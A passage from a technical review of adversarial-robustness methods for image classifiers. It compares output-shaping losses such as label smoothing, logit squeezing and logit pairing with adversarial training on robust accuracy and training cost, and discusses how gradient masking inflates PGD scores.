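The first part of $M^2$ is much larger in these examples, so the conflict has little effect on training. At output D, raising $M$ pushes the runner-up's logit down about 27 times as hard as the logit of any other wrong class, compared with 32 times for cross-entropy.

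When the wrong classes have equal probabilities, $M$ is the distance from uniform that Wang and colleagues penalise, multiplied by 1.05 for ten classes. Wang and colleagues make the network less confident by adding this distance to the loss, while Fakorede and colleagues make it more confident by subtracting it.

### Equalising the wrong classes

Yang, Lin and colleagues define a confidence threshold as the true-class probability above which an input is almost certain to be classified correctly. It is normally 0.5, because a class with more than half the probability must rank first. If the wrong classes all have equal probability, the true class ranks first once its probability exceeds 1/K for K classes, or 0.1 for ten, though they give a slightly higher figure of 1/(K − 1). They argue that an attacker then has to push the true class's probability much lower to cause a mistake.

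The argument assumes that the wrong classes stay equal during the attack, but an attacker would try to raise just one of them. Lowering $s$ at adversarial examples partly addresses this problem, because those examples were already perturbed to raise a wrong class.

Like complement entropy, $s$ can't train a classifier by itself, so the loss uses it to scale up cross-entropy:

$$L = e^{\gamma s} \cdot (-\ln p_y)$$

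With ten classes, $s$ is at most 1/3, so at γ = 3 the factor ranges from 1 to 2.7. The factor is 1.09 for output A and 1.47 for output D. Yang, Lin and colleagues also raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, because the network might otherwise converge to equal probabilities before it has learned anything.

The method uses the new loss for both the training attack and the weight update. An attack that raises this loss lowers the true class's probability and concentrates the rest on the leading wrong class. Against a network with standard adversarial training, PGD succeeded on 51.45% of images when it used the new loss and 48.65% when it used cross-entropy. The method could therefore help by producing better training examples, by flattening the output, or both, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

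The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, 50 passes through the data and a perturbation bound of 8/255. The first row is the network without the term.

| γ | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | PGD minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.29% | 50.5% | 47.0% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 82.2% | 52.45% | 46.6% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 81.88% | 54.35% | 46.5% | 7.9 |
| 3 | 80.69% | 56.33% | 47.1% | 9.2 |
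| 4 | 77.87% | 55.75% | 46.8% | 9.0 |
| 5 | 73.74% | 52.45% | 43.1% | 9.4 |

Raising γ from 0 to 3 increased accuracy by 5.8 points under PGD but by only 0.1 under AutoAttack, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points. The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack nearly tripled, as one would expect if flattening mainly makes the cross-entropy gradient less useful to PGD. Training for about 40% longer at γ = 3 restored clean accuracy to 82.72%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was then 45.9%.

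The term did better with forms of adversarial training that need less computation. Fast adversarial training uses a single FGSM step to make each training example, and free adversarial training uses each gradient computation to update both the image and the weights. At γ = 2, the term raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.8% to 42.4% for the fast method and from 43.0% to 44.1% for the free one. Yang, Lin and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 images, so these gains amount to 16 and 11 images.

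The best case for the term comes from TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. TRADES applies cross-entropy to the clean image and adds a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs for the clean and attacked images. A larger weight on the penalty makes the network more robust but lowers its clean accuracy. Yang, Lin and colleagues multiplied both parts by a factor based on $s$:

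| Penalty weight in TRADES | γ | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 86.67% | 46.75% | 41.9% |
| 1 | 5 | 88.27% | 39.3% | 28.8% |
| 6 | 0 | 81.88% | 54.15% | 47.1% |
| 6 | 3 | 84.97% | 52.75% | 47.1% |

With a weight of 6, the term raised clean accuracy by three points without lowering accuracy under AutoAttack. Reducing the weight in ordinary TRADES also raises clean accuracy, but it lowers robust accuracy by several points. The result was similar with a different learning-rate schedule, with clean accuracy rising from 82.03% to 84.82% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.0% to 48.6%. In the second row, the term was too strong and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 13 points.

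### Separating the true class

Fakorede and colleagues run the training attack on cross-entropy and subtract $\beta M$ from the loss when they update the weights. They subtract it only for attacked images on which the true class is still at least as probable as every other class. On the rest, a larger $M$ could mean a lower probability for the true class. For example, if one wrong class has probability 0.90, the true class has 0.05 and the others share the remaining 0.05, $M$ is 0.29. Moving the true class's 0.05 to the leading wrong class raises $M$ to 0.32.

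They argue that the term complements cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence because it doesn't come from information theory. But when the wrong classes are equal, its gradient on the logits points in exactly the same direction as that of cross-entropy. The difference is in the size of the pull. With ten classes and β = 3, the setting they chose, the term makes the pull four times as strong for an image whose true class has a probability of 0.9, and 1.7 times as strong at 0.2. It therefore works mainly by giving more weight to attacked images that the network already classifies correctly. (These figures follow from the formula and are not results from the paper.)

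The table shows the effect on standard adversarial training, with a bound of 8/255 and averages over three runs.

| Dataset and network | Clean, without term | Clean, with term | AutoAttack, without term | AutoAttack, with term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.10% | 83.88% | 47.95% | 49.56% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.23% | 86.11% | 51.92% | 53.57% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 78.76% | 78.69% | 43.23% | 45.95% |
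| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.59% | 57.96% | 24.07% | 26.38% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 92.57% | 92.10% | 45.95% | 47.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 48.83% | 49.73% | 17.91% | 20.01% |

Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in every row, by 1.2 to 2.7 points, and clean accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Adding the term to TRADES gave similar gains of 1.1 to 2.9 points. The gains are many times larger than the variation between runs. On this evidence, a term that sharpens the output produced a small but repeatable improvement in robustness.

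The improvement looks larger under PGD on a margin loss, which Fakorede and colleagues call the CW attack. On SVHN, the term added 5.2 points under that attack but only 1.2 under AutoAttack. They take the margin-loss results as evidence that the network copes better with attacks it didn't see in training. Part of the gain, however, seems to come from the attack becoming less effective, as the results for different weights on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet suggest:

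| β | Clean | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on a margin loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.23% | 56.32% | 54.95% | 51.92% |
| 1 | 86.75% | 56.77% | 57.07% | 53.16% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 56.78% | 57.49% | 53.57% |
| 5 | 85.59% | 56.37% | 57.81% | 52.73% |

Between β = 3 and β = 5, accuracy rose under the margin-loss attack and fell under AutoAttack. The gap between the two accuracies grew from 3.0 points without the term to 5.1 points at β = 5. This gap is far smaller than those in networks without adversarial training, but large enough to mislead a developer who chose β using only the margin-loss attack.

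Fakorede and colleagues also attacked networks by changing the pixels to reduce $M$. Against a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, this reduced accuracy to 53.95%, compared with 52.78% for PGD on cross-entropy. They conclude that training to raise $M$ shouldn't mask gradients, since $M$ has useful gradients. But they ran this attack on networks trained without the term, so the AutoAttack results are better evidence that networks trained with it are more robust.

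The paper doesn't compare the term with giving correctly classified images more weight under cross-entropy. Weighting can raise or lower scores considerably. In the same tests, MAIL, a 2021 method that reweights training images, scored higher than standard adversarial training under PGD (60.49% compared with 56.32%) but lower under AutoAttack (47.11% compared with 51.92%).

Adding $M$ also improved adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to withstand small changes to its own weights as well as to the images. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 2.8 points, to 56.71%. The term adds little computation, at most four seconds per pass through the data for a ResNet-18 on one A100 graphics card.

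### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing, the main method of Kannan and colleagues, doesn't prescribe a shape for the output. It penalises any difference between the logits for an image and those for its adversarial version:

$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|z(x_i) - z(x'_i)\big\|^2$$

TRADES has a similar aim to logit pairing but compares probabilities instead of logits. Logit pairing can be combined with cross-entropy on clean images only, on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, or on adversarial images only. Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended the mix.

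Mosbach and colleagues tested all three versions. Their strongest CIFAR-10 attack used 400 steps and 100 random starts at a bound of 16/255, twice the usual one.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, default settings | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, with pairing | 71.5% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Half adversarial | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Half adversarial, with pairing | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
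| All adversarial | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| All adversarial, with pairing | 65.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

Mosbach and colleagues report a 3.4-point advantage for pairing (10.7% against 7.3%), but the two networks also differ in whether cross-entropy was applied to the adversarial images. The closest comparison at the same mix of images is 10.5% against 7.3%, a gain of 3.2 points, with clean accuracy 3.4 points lower. The gain disappeared when training used only adversarial images.

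Under the default attack, adding pairing to full adversarial training raised accuracy by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on MNIST. But under the strongest attacks, pairing lowered it by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on MNIST (from 88.0% to 85.7%). So even in networks trained entirely on adversarial examples, an output term can make PGD less effective without adding robustness.

On MNIST, accuracy under an attack with 10,000 random starts was 88.9% for adversarial logit pairing with cross-entropy on clean images alone, about the same as for adversarial training, and 4.1% for clean logit pairing. The two pairing penalties are similar in form, but adversarial logit pairing runs PGD during training and constrains the logits at the points PGD finds.

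The same method failed on Tiny ImageNet. Training with pairing, and with cross-entropy on clean images only, gave 0.8% accuracy under a strong attack aimed at a random label. Kannan and colleagues had released a network of this kind, pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, and its accuracy fell from 31.8% under the default attack to 3.6% under the stronger one. Pairing did help when half the training images were adversarial, raising accuracy under attack from 9.4% to 13.5%. When all were adversarial, it raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.2 points.

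Pairing therefore seems to help most when cross-entropy alone gives the adversarial images too little weight. Mosbach and colleagues weren't sure that even the remaining gains were real, because pairing can distort the loss surface. The 3.4-point advantage on CIFAR-10 is only 34 images out of 1,000.

### Label smoothing and one-step training

Label smoothing is easy to combine with adversarial training, since the trainer only has to change the labels of the adversarial examples. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, suspected that it explained the high scores of several newer defences. To test this, they built a deliberately poor method called Mask-AT, which handles each batch of images as follows:

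1. Add uniform random noise of up to η times the perturbation bound to every pixel value.
2. Take one FGSM step from the noisy image.
3. Move any pixel value outside the permitted box back to its nearest edge.
4. Update the weights using labels that give the true class 1 − δ and divide δ equally among the wrong classes.

Without smoothing, larger noise raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 but reduced its accuracy under PGD. At η = 6, accuracy under 20-step PGD was about zero. Raising δ to 0.75, with no other change, increased it to about 75%.

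The training examples at η = 6 are mostly random. With a bound of 8/255, the noise moves each value by up to 48 levels, while an FGSM step of the usual size moves it by 8. For two-thirds of the values, the noise exceeds 16 levels, so the step can't bring the value back inside the box, and the direction of the noise determines which edge it ends at. Mask-AT is therefore close to the recipe of smoothing and random noise that Shafahi and colleagues used without adversarial training, and it produces the same high scores under PGD.

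To expose the masking, Naseer and colleagues designed an attack guided by a second network, the surrogate, whose gradients are not masked. At each step, the attack makes the target network's logits more like the surrogate's logits for the altered image and less like its own logits for the original. It also uses the surrogate's logits to rescale the target's before computing cross-entropy. The table compares Mask-AT with standard adversarial training, both with smoothed labels, on WideResNets at a bound of 8/255.

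| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | PGD on a margin loss, 100 steps | Guided attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mask-AT, δ = 0.75 | 93.4% | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10, standard, δ = 0.5 | 86.2% | 46.8% | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-100, Mask-AT, δ = 0.75 | 74.2% | 39.5% | 25.2% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100, standard, δ = 0.5 | 60.2% | 25.6% | 23.6% | 23.4% |

Under PGD, Mask-AT appears far more robust than standard adversarial training on both datasets, but it is less robust under the guided attack. The 29.7% figure is an upper bound that was still falling as the number of steps increased, from 41.2% after ten steps and 34.7% after 20.

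Feature scattering and adversarial mixup, two published defences that combine smoothing with other ways of making training examples, failed similarly. With δ between 0.5 and 0.7, they had 42.0% and 43.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under 100-step PGD, but 1.1% and 1.9% under the guided attack. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced feature scattering's accuracy from 74.7% on clean images to 24.7% after 5,000 queries. It therefore missed about a third of the images on which the guided attack succeeded.

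A good training attack removes most of this effect. When Naseer and colleagues replaced the single FGSM step with ten steps of PGD, smoothing no longer produced large false gains. In the table, the scores of the two networks with standard training vary by at most 2.2 points across the three attacks.

Smoothing may still affect such a network's actual robustness. Naseer and colleagues cite Pang and colleagues' finding that moderate smoothing helps adversarial training and excessive smoothing harms it. As an example of harm, they note that the accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 under the guided attack fell from 52.8% without smoothing to 51.9% at δ = 0.5. Their results allow five more comparisons, covering TRADES and standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and in all five the smoothed network scored 0.3 to 0.9 points higher.

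## Accuracy and training time compared with adversarial training

An output penalty adds almost no computation to a training step. For ten classes, the distance penalty of Wang and colleagues takes ten subtractions, ten squarings, nine additions and a square root per image. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that WideResNet-70-16, a large network common in robustness research, needs 38.81 billion operations to process a single image. The penalty's share of the computation would be negligible even with 1,000 classes.

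### Passes through the network

Nearly all the computation in training goes into passes through the network. An ordinary update needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient. Each step of PGD needs the same pair. Adversarial training with k PGD steps therefore takes k + 1 pairs per update, k to build the adversarial examples and one to change the weights. Seven-step training takes eight pairs, and the 40-step training common on MNIST takes 41.

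Shafahi and colleagues used this count to compare their CIFAR-10 networks with that of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained for 80,000 updates with seven-step PGD. Each of those updates counts as eight ordinary ones, so the training took as much computation as 640,000 ordinary updates. The squeezed network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked most thoroughly was trained for 160,000 updates, which took a quarter as much computation.

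Counting passes somewhat overstates the difference in training time. An attack step requires the gradient with respect to the pixels but not the weights, so its backward pass can be faster. Some tasks, such as loading the images, also take the same time regardless of the number of passes. That may be why Complement Objective Training, which doubles the passes, took only 1.6 times as long as ordinary training.

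### Extra updates

A loss that makes each update faster can also require more updates, which offsets some of the time saved. Shafahi and colleagues trained several of their networks for different lengths of time, adding Gaussian noise to the images in every case. The table shows accuracy under PGD, with 40 steps on MNIST and 20 on the other datasets.

| Training | Updates | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
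| MNIST, smoothing, α = 0.95, σ = 0.3 | 100,000 | 60.70% |
| The same | 400,000 | 74.02% |
| The same | 2,000,000 | 83.60% |
| CIFAR-10, squeezing, β = 10, σ = 20 | 80,000 | 45.46% |
| The same | 160,000 | 52.55% |
| CIFAR-100, squeezing, β = 5, σ = 20 | 80,000 | 22.91% |
| The same | 160,000 | 30.91% |

Longer training didn't always help. A smoothed CIFAR-10 network with α = 0.95 and σ = 30 had 53.93% accuracy under attack after 160,000 updates but 47.27% after 240,000. The scores come from attacks that miss many adversarial examples on such networks, so some of the gains may reflect stronger gradient masking.

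The paper gives training times only for CIFAR-100. The squeezed network trained for 160,000 updates took 28.8 hours and adversarial training took 34.3 hours, a saving of only 16%. The adversarial training used two-step PGD, which needs just three forward and backward passes per update, and the squeezed network was trained for more updates.

These hours also give a rough estimate of how long stronger adversarial training would take. At the same speed, 80,000 ordinary updates would take 14.4 hours. If the adversarially trained network had 80,000 updates, as on CIFAR-10, each one took about 2.4 times as long as an ordinary update, and each attack step added about 0.7 of an ordinary update's time. Seven-step training would then take about 84 hours, nearly three times as long as squeezing. So the time saved by squeezing depends mostly on which version of adversarial training it replaces.

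There is even less evidence about the other losses. Chen, Liang and colleagues claim that Guided Complement Entropy has "no additional computational cost" but report no training times. Wang and colleagues report none for the distance penalty either.

### Tuning and failed runs

The search for good settings adds training time beyond a single run. Logit squeezing with noise has three settings to choose, which are the penalty weight β, the noise level σ and the number of updates. Label smoothing has a share α in place of β. Shafahi and colleagues report 19 CIFAR-10 networks with different settings. Training them took 2.8 million updates in total, over four times the computation needed to train the one adversarially trained network they were meant to replace.

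The noise level σ has to be fairly precise. On MNIST with α = 0.2, accuracy under PGD was 15.59% at σ = 0.1, 76.86% at σ = 0.4 and 66.34% at σ = 0.7. Settings don't carry over between datasets. A squeezing weight β of 10 gave the best CIFAR-10 results but made training fail on MNIST. Shafahi and colleagues say that training on CIFAR-10 with a large β often fails too, while training with label smoothing rarely does, even at very large α.

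The distance penalty has no published value of τ to start from, and a poor choice of α in Guided Complement Entropy also lowers clean accuracy.

Adversarial training also has settings to tune, such as the step size, the number of steps and, in TRADES, the weight of the penalty. But tuning an output-shape loss has an extra problem, because a developer who compares candidates using a short PGD attack may choose the network whose robustness the attack overestimates most, as happened when Fu and colleagues chose α = 0.9.

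Stronger tests increase the compute needed for tuning. In AutoAttack, Square Attack alone makes up to 5,000 queries for each image that survived the earlier attacks. If 44% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images survive, that is about 22 million forward passes, the same number as in 440 passes through the training set. A network with almost no robustness takes much less compute to test, because few images are left when Square Attack begins.

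### Free and fast adversarial training

The case for output-shape losses depended on adversarial training being slow, but faster versions appeared at about the same time. In 2019, Shafahi, Ghiasi and Goldstein, who had worked on label smoothing and logit squeezing, published free adversarial training with several colleagues. *SORA* (2026) notes that this method removes the overhead of the attack, because one backward pass produces gradients for both the weights and the pixels.

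The trainer changes the weights to lower the loss and the pixels to raise it, and repeats this several times on each batch. The perturbation builds up over the repeats much as it does in PGD. The trainer makes fewer passes through the dataset to keep the total computation close to that of ordinary training.

Fast adversarial training followed in 2020, introduced by Wong, Rice and Kolter in *Fast is better than free*. It takes one FGSM step from a random point in the box, so each update needs two forward and two backward passes. *Fast is better than free* reports 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after six minutes of training, compared with ten hours for free adversarial training to reach the same accuracy. On ImageNet at 2/255, fast adversarial training reached 43% in 12 hours and free adversarial training took 50. Part of the speed came from general techniques for training networks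 quickly, which would shorten ordinary training too.

Fast adversarial training removes most of the advantage that Shafahi and colleagues claimed for squeezing. It uses two forward-backward passes per update, so 80,000 updates take as much computation as the 160,000 ordinary updates that their most thoroughly attacked CIFAR-10 network needed.

One-step training can fail suddenly, however. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero while clean accuracy stays high. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. As Mądry and colleagues had found earlier with FGSM training, the network resists only one-step attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four one-step methods on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet at two perturbation bounds, with averages over three runs:

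| Training | Clean, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.86% | 61.58% | 84.89% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 86.58% | 54.85% | 80.14% | 35.77% |
| N-FGSM | 86.34% | 59.81% | 74.73% | 41.65% |
| $l^p$-FGSM | 85.71% | 62.12% | 79.81% | 42.43% |

Plain FGSM training did well at the smaller bound but lost all robustness at the larger one, where it had the highest clean accuracy of the four. Choosing by clean accuracy alone would therefore have selected the only network with no robustness. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) explains that N-FGSM prevents this collapse by adding stronger noise before the step and not clipping the result. The $l^p$ version instead computes the step under a different measure of distance, without the added noise.

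PGD overestimates the robustness of these networks too. At 8/255, the $l^p$ network had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD, almost nine points more than under AutoAttack.

With precautions, one-step training comes close to multi-step training at the usual bounds. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared N-FGSM, a one-step method, with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100 at four perturbation bounds. At the smallest bound, N-FGSM had 22.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 23.78% for PGD training, which needs 11 pairs of forward and backward passes per update instead of two. At the largest, N-FGSM fell to 0.00%, while PGD training kept 4.13%. Adding a term meant to prevent catastrophic overfitting raised N-FGSM to 3.46%.

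Researchers are still working on the problem. *SORA* adjusts the size of the attack step during training and introduces a measure, PertAlign, to predict the collapse early. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) aims to compare the many competing methods fairly.

### The most robust networks today

Some groups reduced the computation needed for adversarial training, while others used far more. The table shows four results from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list as of April 2026, all at 8/255. For each, accuracy under the best attack recorded on RobustBench was the same as under AutoAttack.

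| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading network (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |
| Best without extra images (2024) | 86.10% | 58.09% | none |
| Fast adversarial training (2020) | 83.34% | 43.21% | none |
| Free adversarial training (2019) | 86.11% | 41.47% | none |

The leading network on RobustBench comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Another network on the list has a higher accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, but a different attack reduced it to 73.10%, so even AutoAttack can overstate the robust accuracy of a top network by about two percentage points. RobustBench doesn't record how much computation each network took to train.

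Wu and colleagues report a slightly better result with a large vision transformer called ViT-L/2, 95.76% on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack. They measured this themselves, and it wasn't on the April list. They trained the model for 10,000 epochs using ten-step TRADES, on real images and synthetic ones from a diffusion model. If an epoch means 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, this is about 488,000 updates of 1,024 images each. At their stated speed of 3.18 updates per second, training would have taken about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large system of specialised Google processors. This estimate leaves out the time needed to produce the synthetic images, which they took from an earlier project.

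Wu and colleagues found that adding synthetic images raised a smaller transformer's clean and robust accuracy by about 17 points each. Trained on the real images alone, the model reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. When 90% of the training images were synthetic, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%.

On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, the leading model on RobustBench, trained on 50 million synthetic images, has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues report 82.45% clean accuracy and 44.07% under AutoAttack.

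On ImageNet, researchers usually test at the smaller bound of 4/255. *VanillaBench* covers 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks from RobustBench, which average 73.12% accuracy on clean images and 46.69% under AutoAttack. The ten most robust average 77.94% on clean images. Training time is still a constraint at this scale. To reduce it, *Generalist++* (2025) used three PGD steps on ImageNet instead of ten, which cuts each update from 11 pairs of forward and backward passes to four.

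Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy in nearly every case. *VanillaBench* compares robust networks with ordinary networks of identical architecture where figures for both exist. Clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points for 41 CIFAR-10 networks, 14.0 for ten CIFAR-100 networks and 8.5 for 30 ImageNet networks. One ImageNet network beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points, but every CIFAR network in the comparison did worse.

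### The methods side by side

The table gives the lowest robust accuracy found for each method at the stated bound. The year is when researchers published the network or its results. The last column gives the number of paired forward and backward passes per update, which is 1 for ordinary training. Cells are empty where the sources don't give a value.

| Method | Dataset and bound | Year | Clean | Robust | Test | Passes |
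|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | | 94.78% | 0.0% | AutoAttack, RobustBench | 1 |
| Distance penalty | CIFAR-10 | 2023 | | | Iterative FGSM, Wang and colleagues | 1 |
| Entropy penalty, β = 2 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2020 | 94.71% | 5.01% | PGD, 40 steps, Jin and colleagues | 1 |
| Complement objective | CIFAR-10, 0.04 | 2019 | | 0.0% | Momentum attack, 40 steps, Chen, Liang and colleagues | 2 |
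| Guided Complement Entropy | CIFAR-10, 0.04 | 2019 | 92.82% | 5.91% | PGD, 40 steps, Chen, Liang and colleagues | 1 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.9 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2020 | 94.74% | 0.15% | PGD, diversified starts, Fu and colleagues | 1 |
| Squeezing with noise | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2019 | 90.49% | 40.94% | PGD, 1,000 steps, Shafahi and colleagues | 1 |
| Squeezing with noise | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 2018 | 81.7% | 1.7% | PGD, many starts, Mosbach and colleagues | 1 |
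| ADP, three networks | CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 2020 | 92.8% | 0% | PGD, 50 steps, Yang, Zhang and colleagues | 1 |
| Adversarial training, 7 steps | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | AutoAttack, RobustBench | 8 |
| Free adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2019 | 86.11% | 41.47% | AutoAttack, RobustBench | 1 |
| Fast adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2020 | 83.34% | 43.21% | AutoAttack, RobustBench | 2 |
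| Adversarial training, wrong classes equalised | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2022 | 80.69% | 47.1% | AutoAttack, Yang, Lin and colleagues | |
| Adversarial training, true class separated | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2024 | 86.11% | 53.57% | AutoAttack, Fakorede and colleagues | |
| RobustBench leader | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack, RobustBench | |
| TRADES, ViT-L/2 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% | AutoAttack, Wu and colleagues | 12 |
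| Adversarial training, average of 30 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 2019–2024 | 73.12% | 46.69% | AutoAttack, *VanillaBench* | |

TRADES with ten steps counts as 12 because each weight update uses both the clean and the attacked image. The count for ADP is per network. The time per update also depends on network and batch size.

Only the CIFAR-10 rows with AutoAttack at 8/255 use the same test, and even these differ in architecture and training data. The two best networks were trained with synthetic images and were much larger than the others. Yang, Lin and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images, so their figure is less precise. The 2022 row used a ResNet-18 and the 2024 row used a WideResNet, so we would learn little about the two output terms by comparing them.

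The other rows come from weaker tests, and full AutoAttack could lower their figures but not raise them. The complement-entropy rows use a bound of 0.04, about 10/255, which is slightly harder to withstand than 8/255. The ensemble's bound of 0.03 is slightly easier. The two squeezing rows differ in bound, architecture and attack, so they can't show how much of the drop from 40.94% to 1.7% comes from the larger bound and how much from the stronger attack.

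### What the saved time is worth

Training with label smoothing takes about an eighth of the computation of seven-step adversarial training, which is about the same as training with no defence. The lower computation would favour smoothing only if the two methods gave comparable protection, but smoothing gives almost none against a strong attack.

It is more useful to compare how much training time each method needs to reach a given robust accuracy. Fast adversarial training reaches about 43% on CIFAR-10 with roughly twice the computation of ordinary training per update. No published result for the distance and entropy penalties, complement entropy or label smoothing comes near this under a strong attack at a similar bound, so their training times cannot be compared on this basis.

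The comparison with adversarial training is unsettled only for logit squeezing with noise. If the true robust accuracy of Shafahi and colleagues' network is close to 40.94%, the network is nearly as robust as one trained with free adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is over four percentage points higher. But the MNIST retest by Mosbach and colleagues suggests that the true robust accuracy may be much lower.

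Training time also matters less when considered over the life of a system, because a developer trains the network once or at intervals, and an adversarially trained network classifies an image as quickly as an ordinary one of the same size. A developer who retrains often or uses very large datasets has more reason to reduce training time, but can do so with one-step training or fewer PGD steps.

Label smoothing is of little use even as a quick, low-level defence, because transferred adversarial examples easily get past it. A developer who sees high accuracy under PGD may also conclude that the system needs no other protection.

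### Clean accuracy and calibration

Guided Complement Entropy slightly improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one update per batch, so it may be worth trying even when robustness isn't a goal. Complement Objective Training brought similar gains but takes longer to train because it needs two updates per batch.

Mild label smoothing can improve accuracy on new images, but smoothing strong enough to mislead PGD does not. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the smoothed networks that did well under PGD were slightly less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks (94.74% against 95.44% on CIFAR-10 and 80.50% against 81.10% on CIFAR-100).

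The same conflict affects calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated network correctly classifies about 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. Ordinary training tends to make networks overconfident, and Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which label smoothing improved calibration.

Good calibration requires only mild smoothing. With ten classes, a target confidence of 95% corresponds to α of about 0.06. At α = 0.9 the target is only 19%, which is far too low for a network that is right on almost 95% of images. The developer could multiply the logits by a constant after training to restore the confidence without changing any decision. But smoothing as mild as α = 0.06 hardly affects accuracy under PGD, so a developer who smooths for calibration would not get even the apparent robustness that heavier smoothing gives.

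Mild smoothing is also used to train some of the most robust networks. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and varied only the amount of smoothing. Without smoothing, the network had 92.72% clean accuracy and 70.52% accuracy under AutoAttack. These rose to 93.03% and 71.07% with a smoothing value of 0.1, and to 93.39% and 70.98% with 0.4. The gain under AutoAttack is only about half a point, but smoothing adds almost no computation and also improved clean accuracy.
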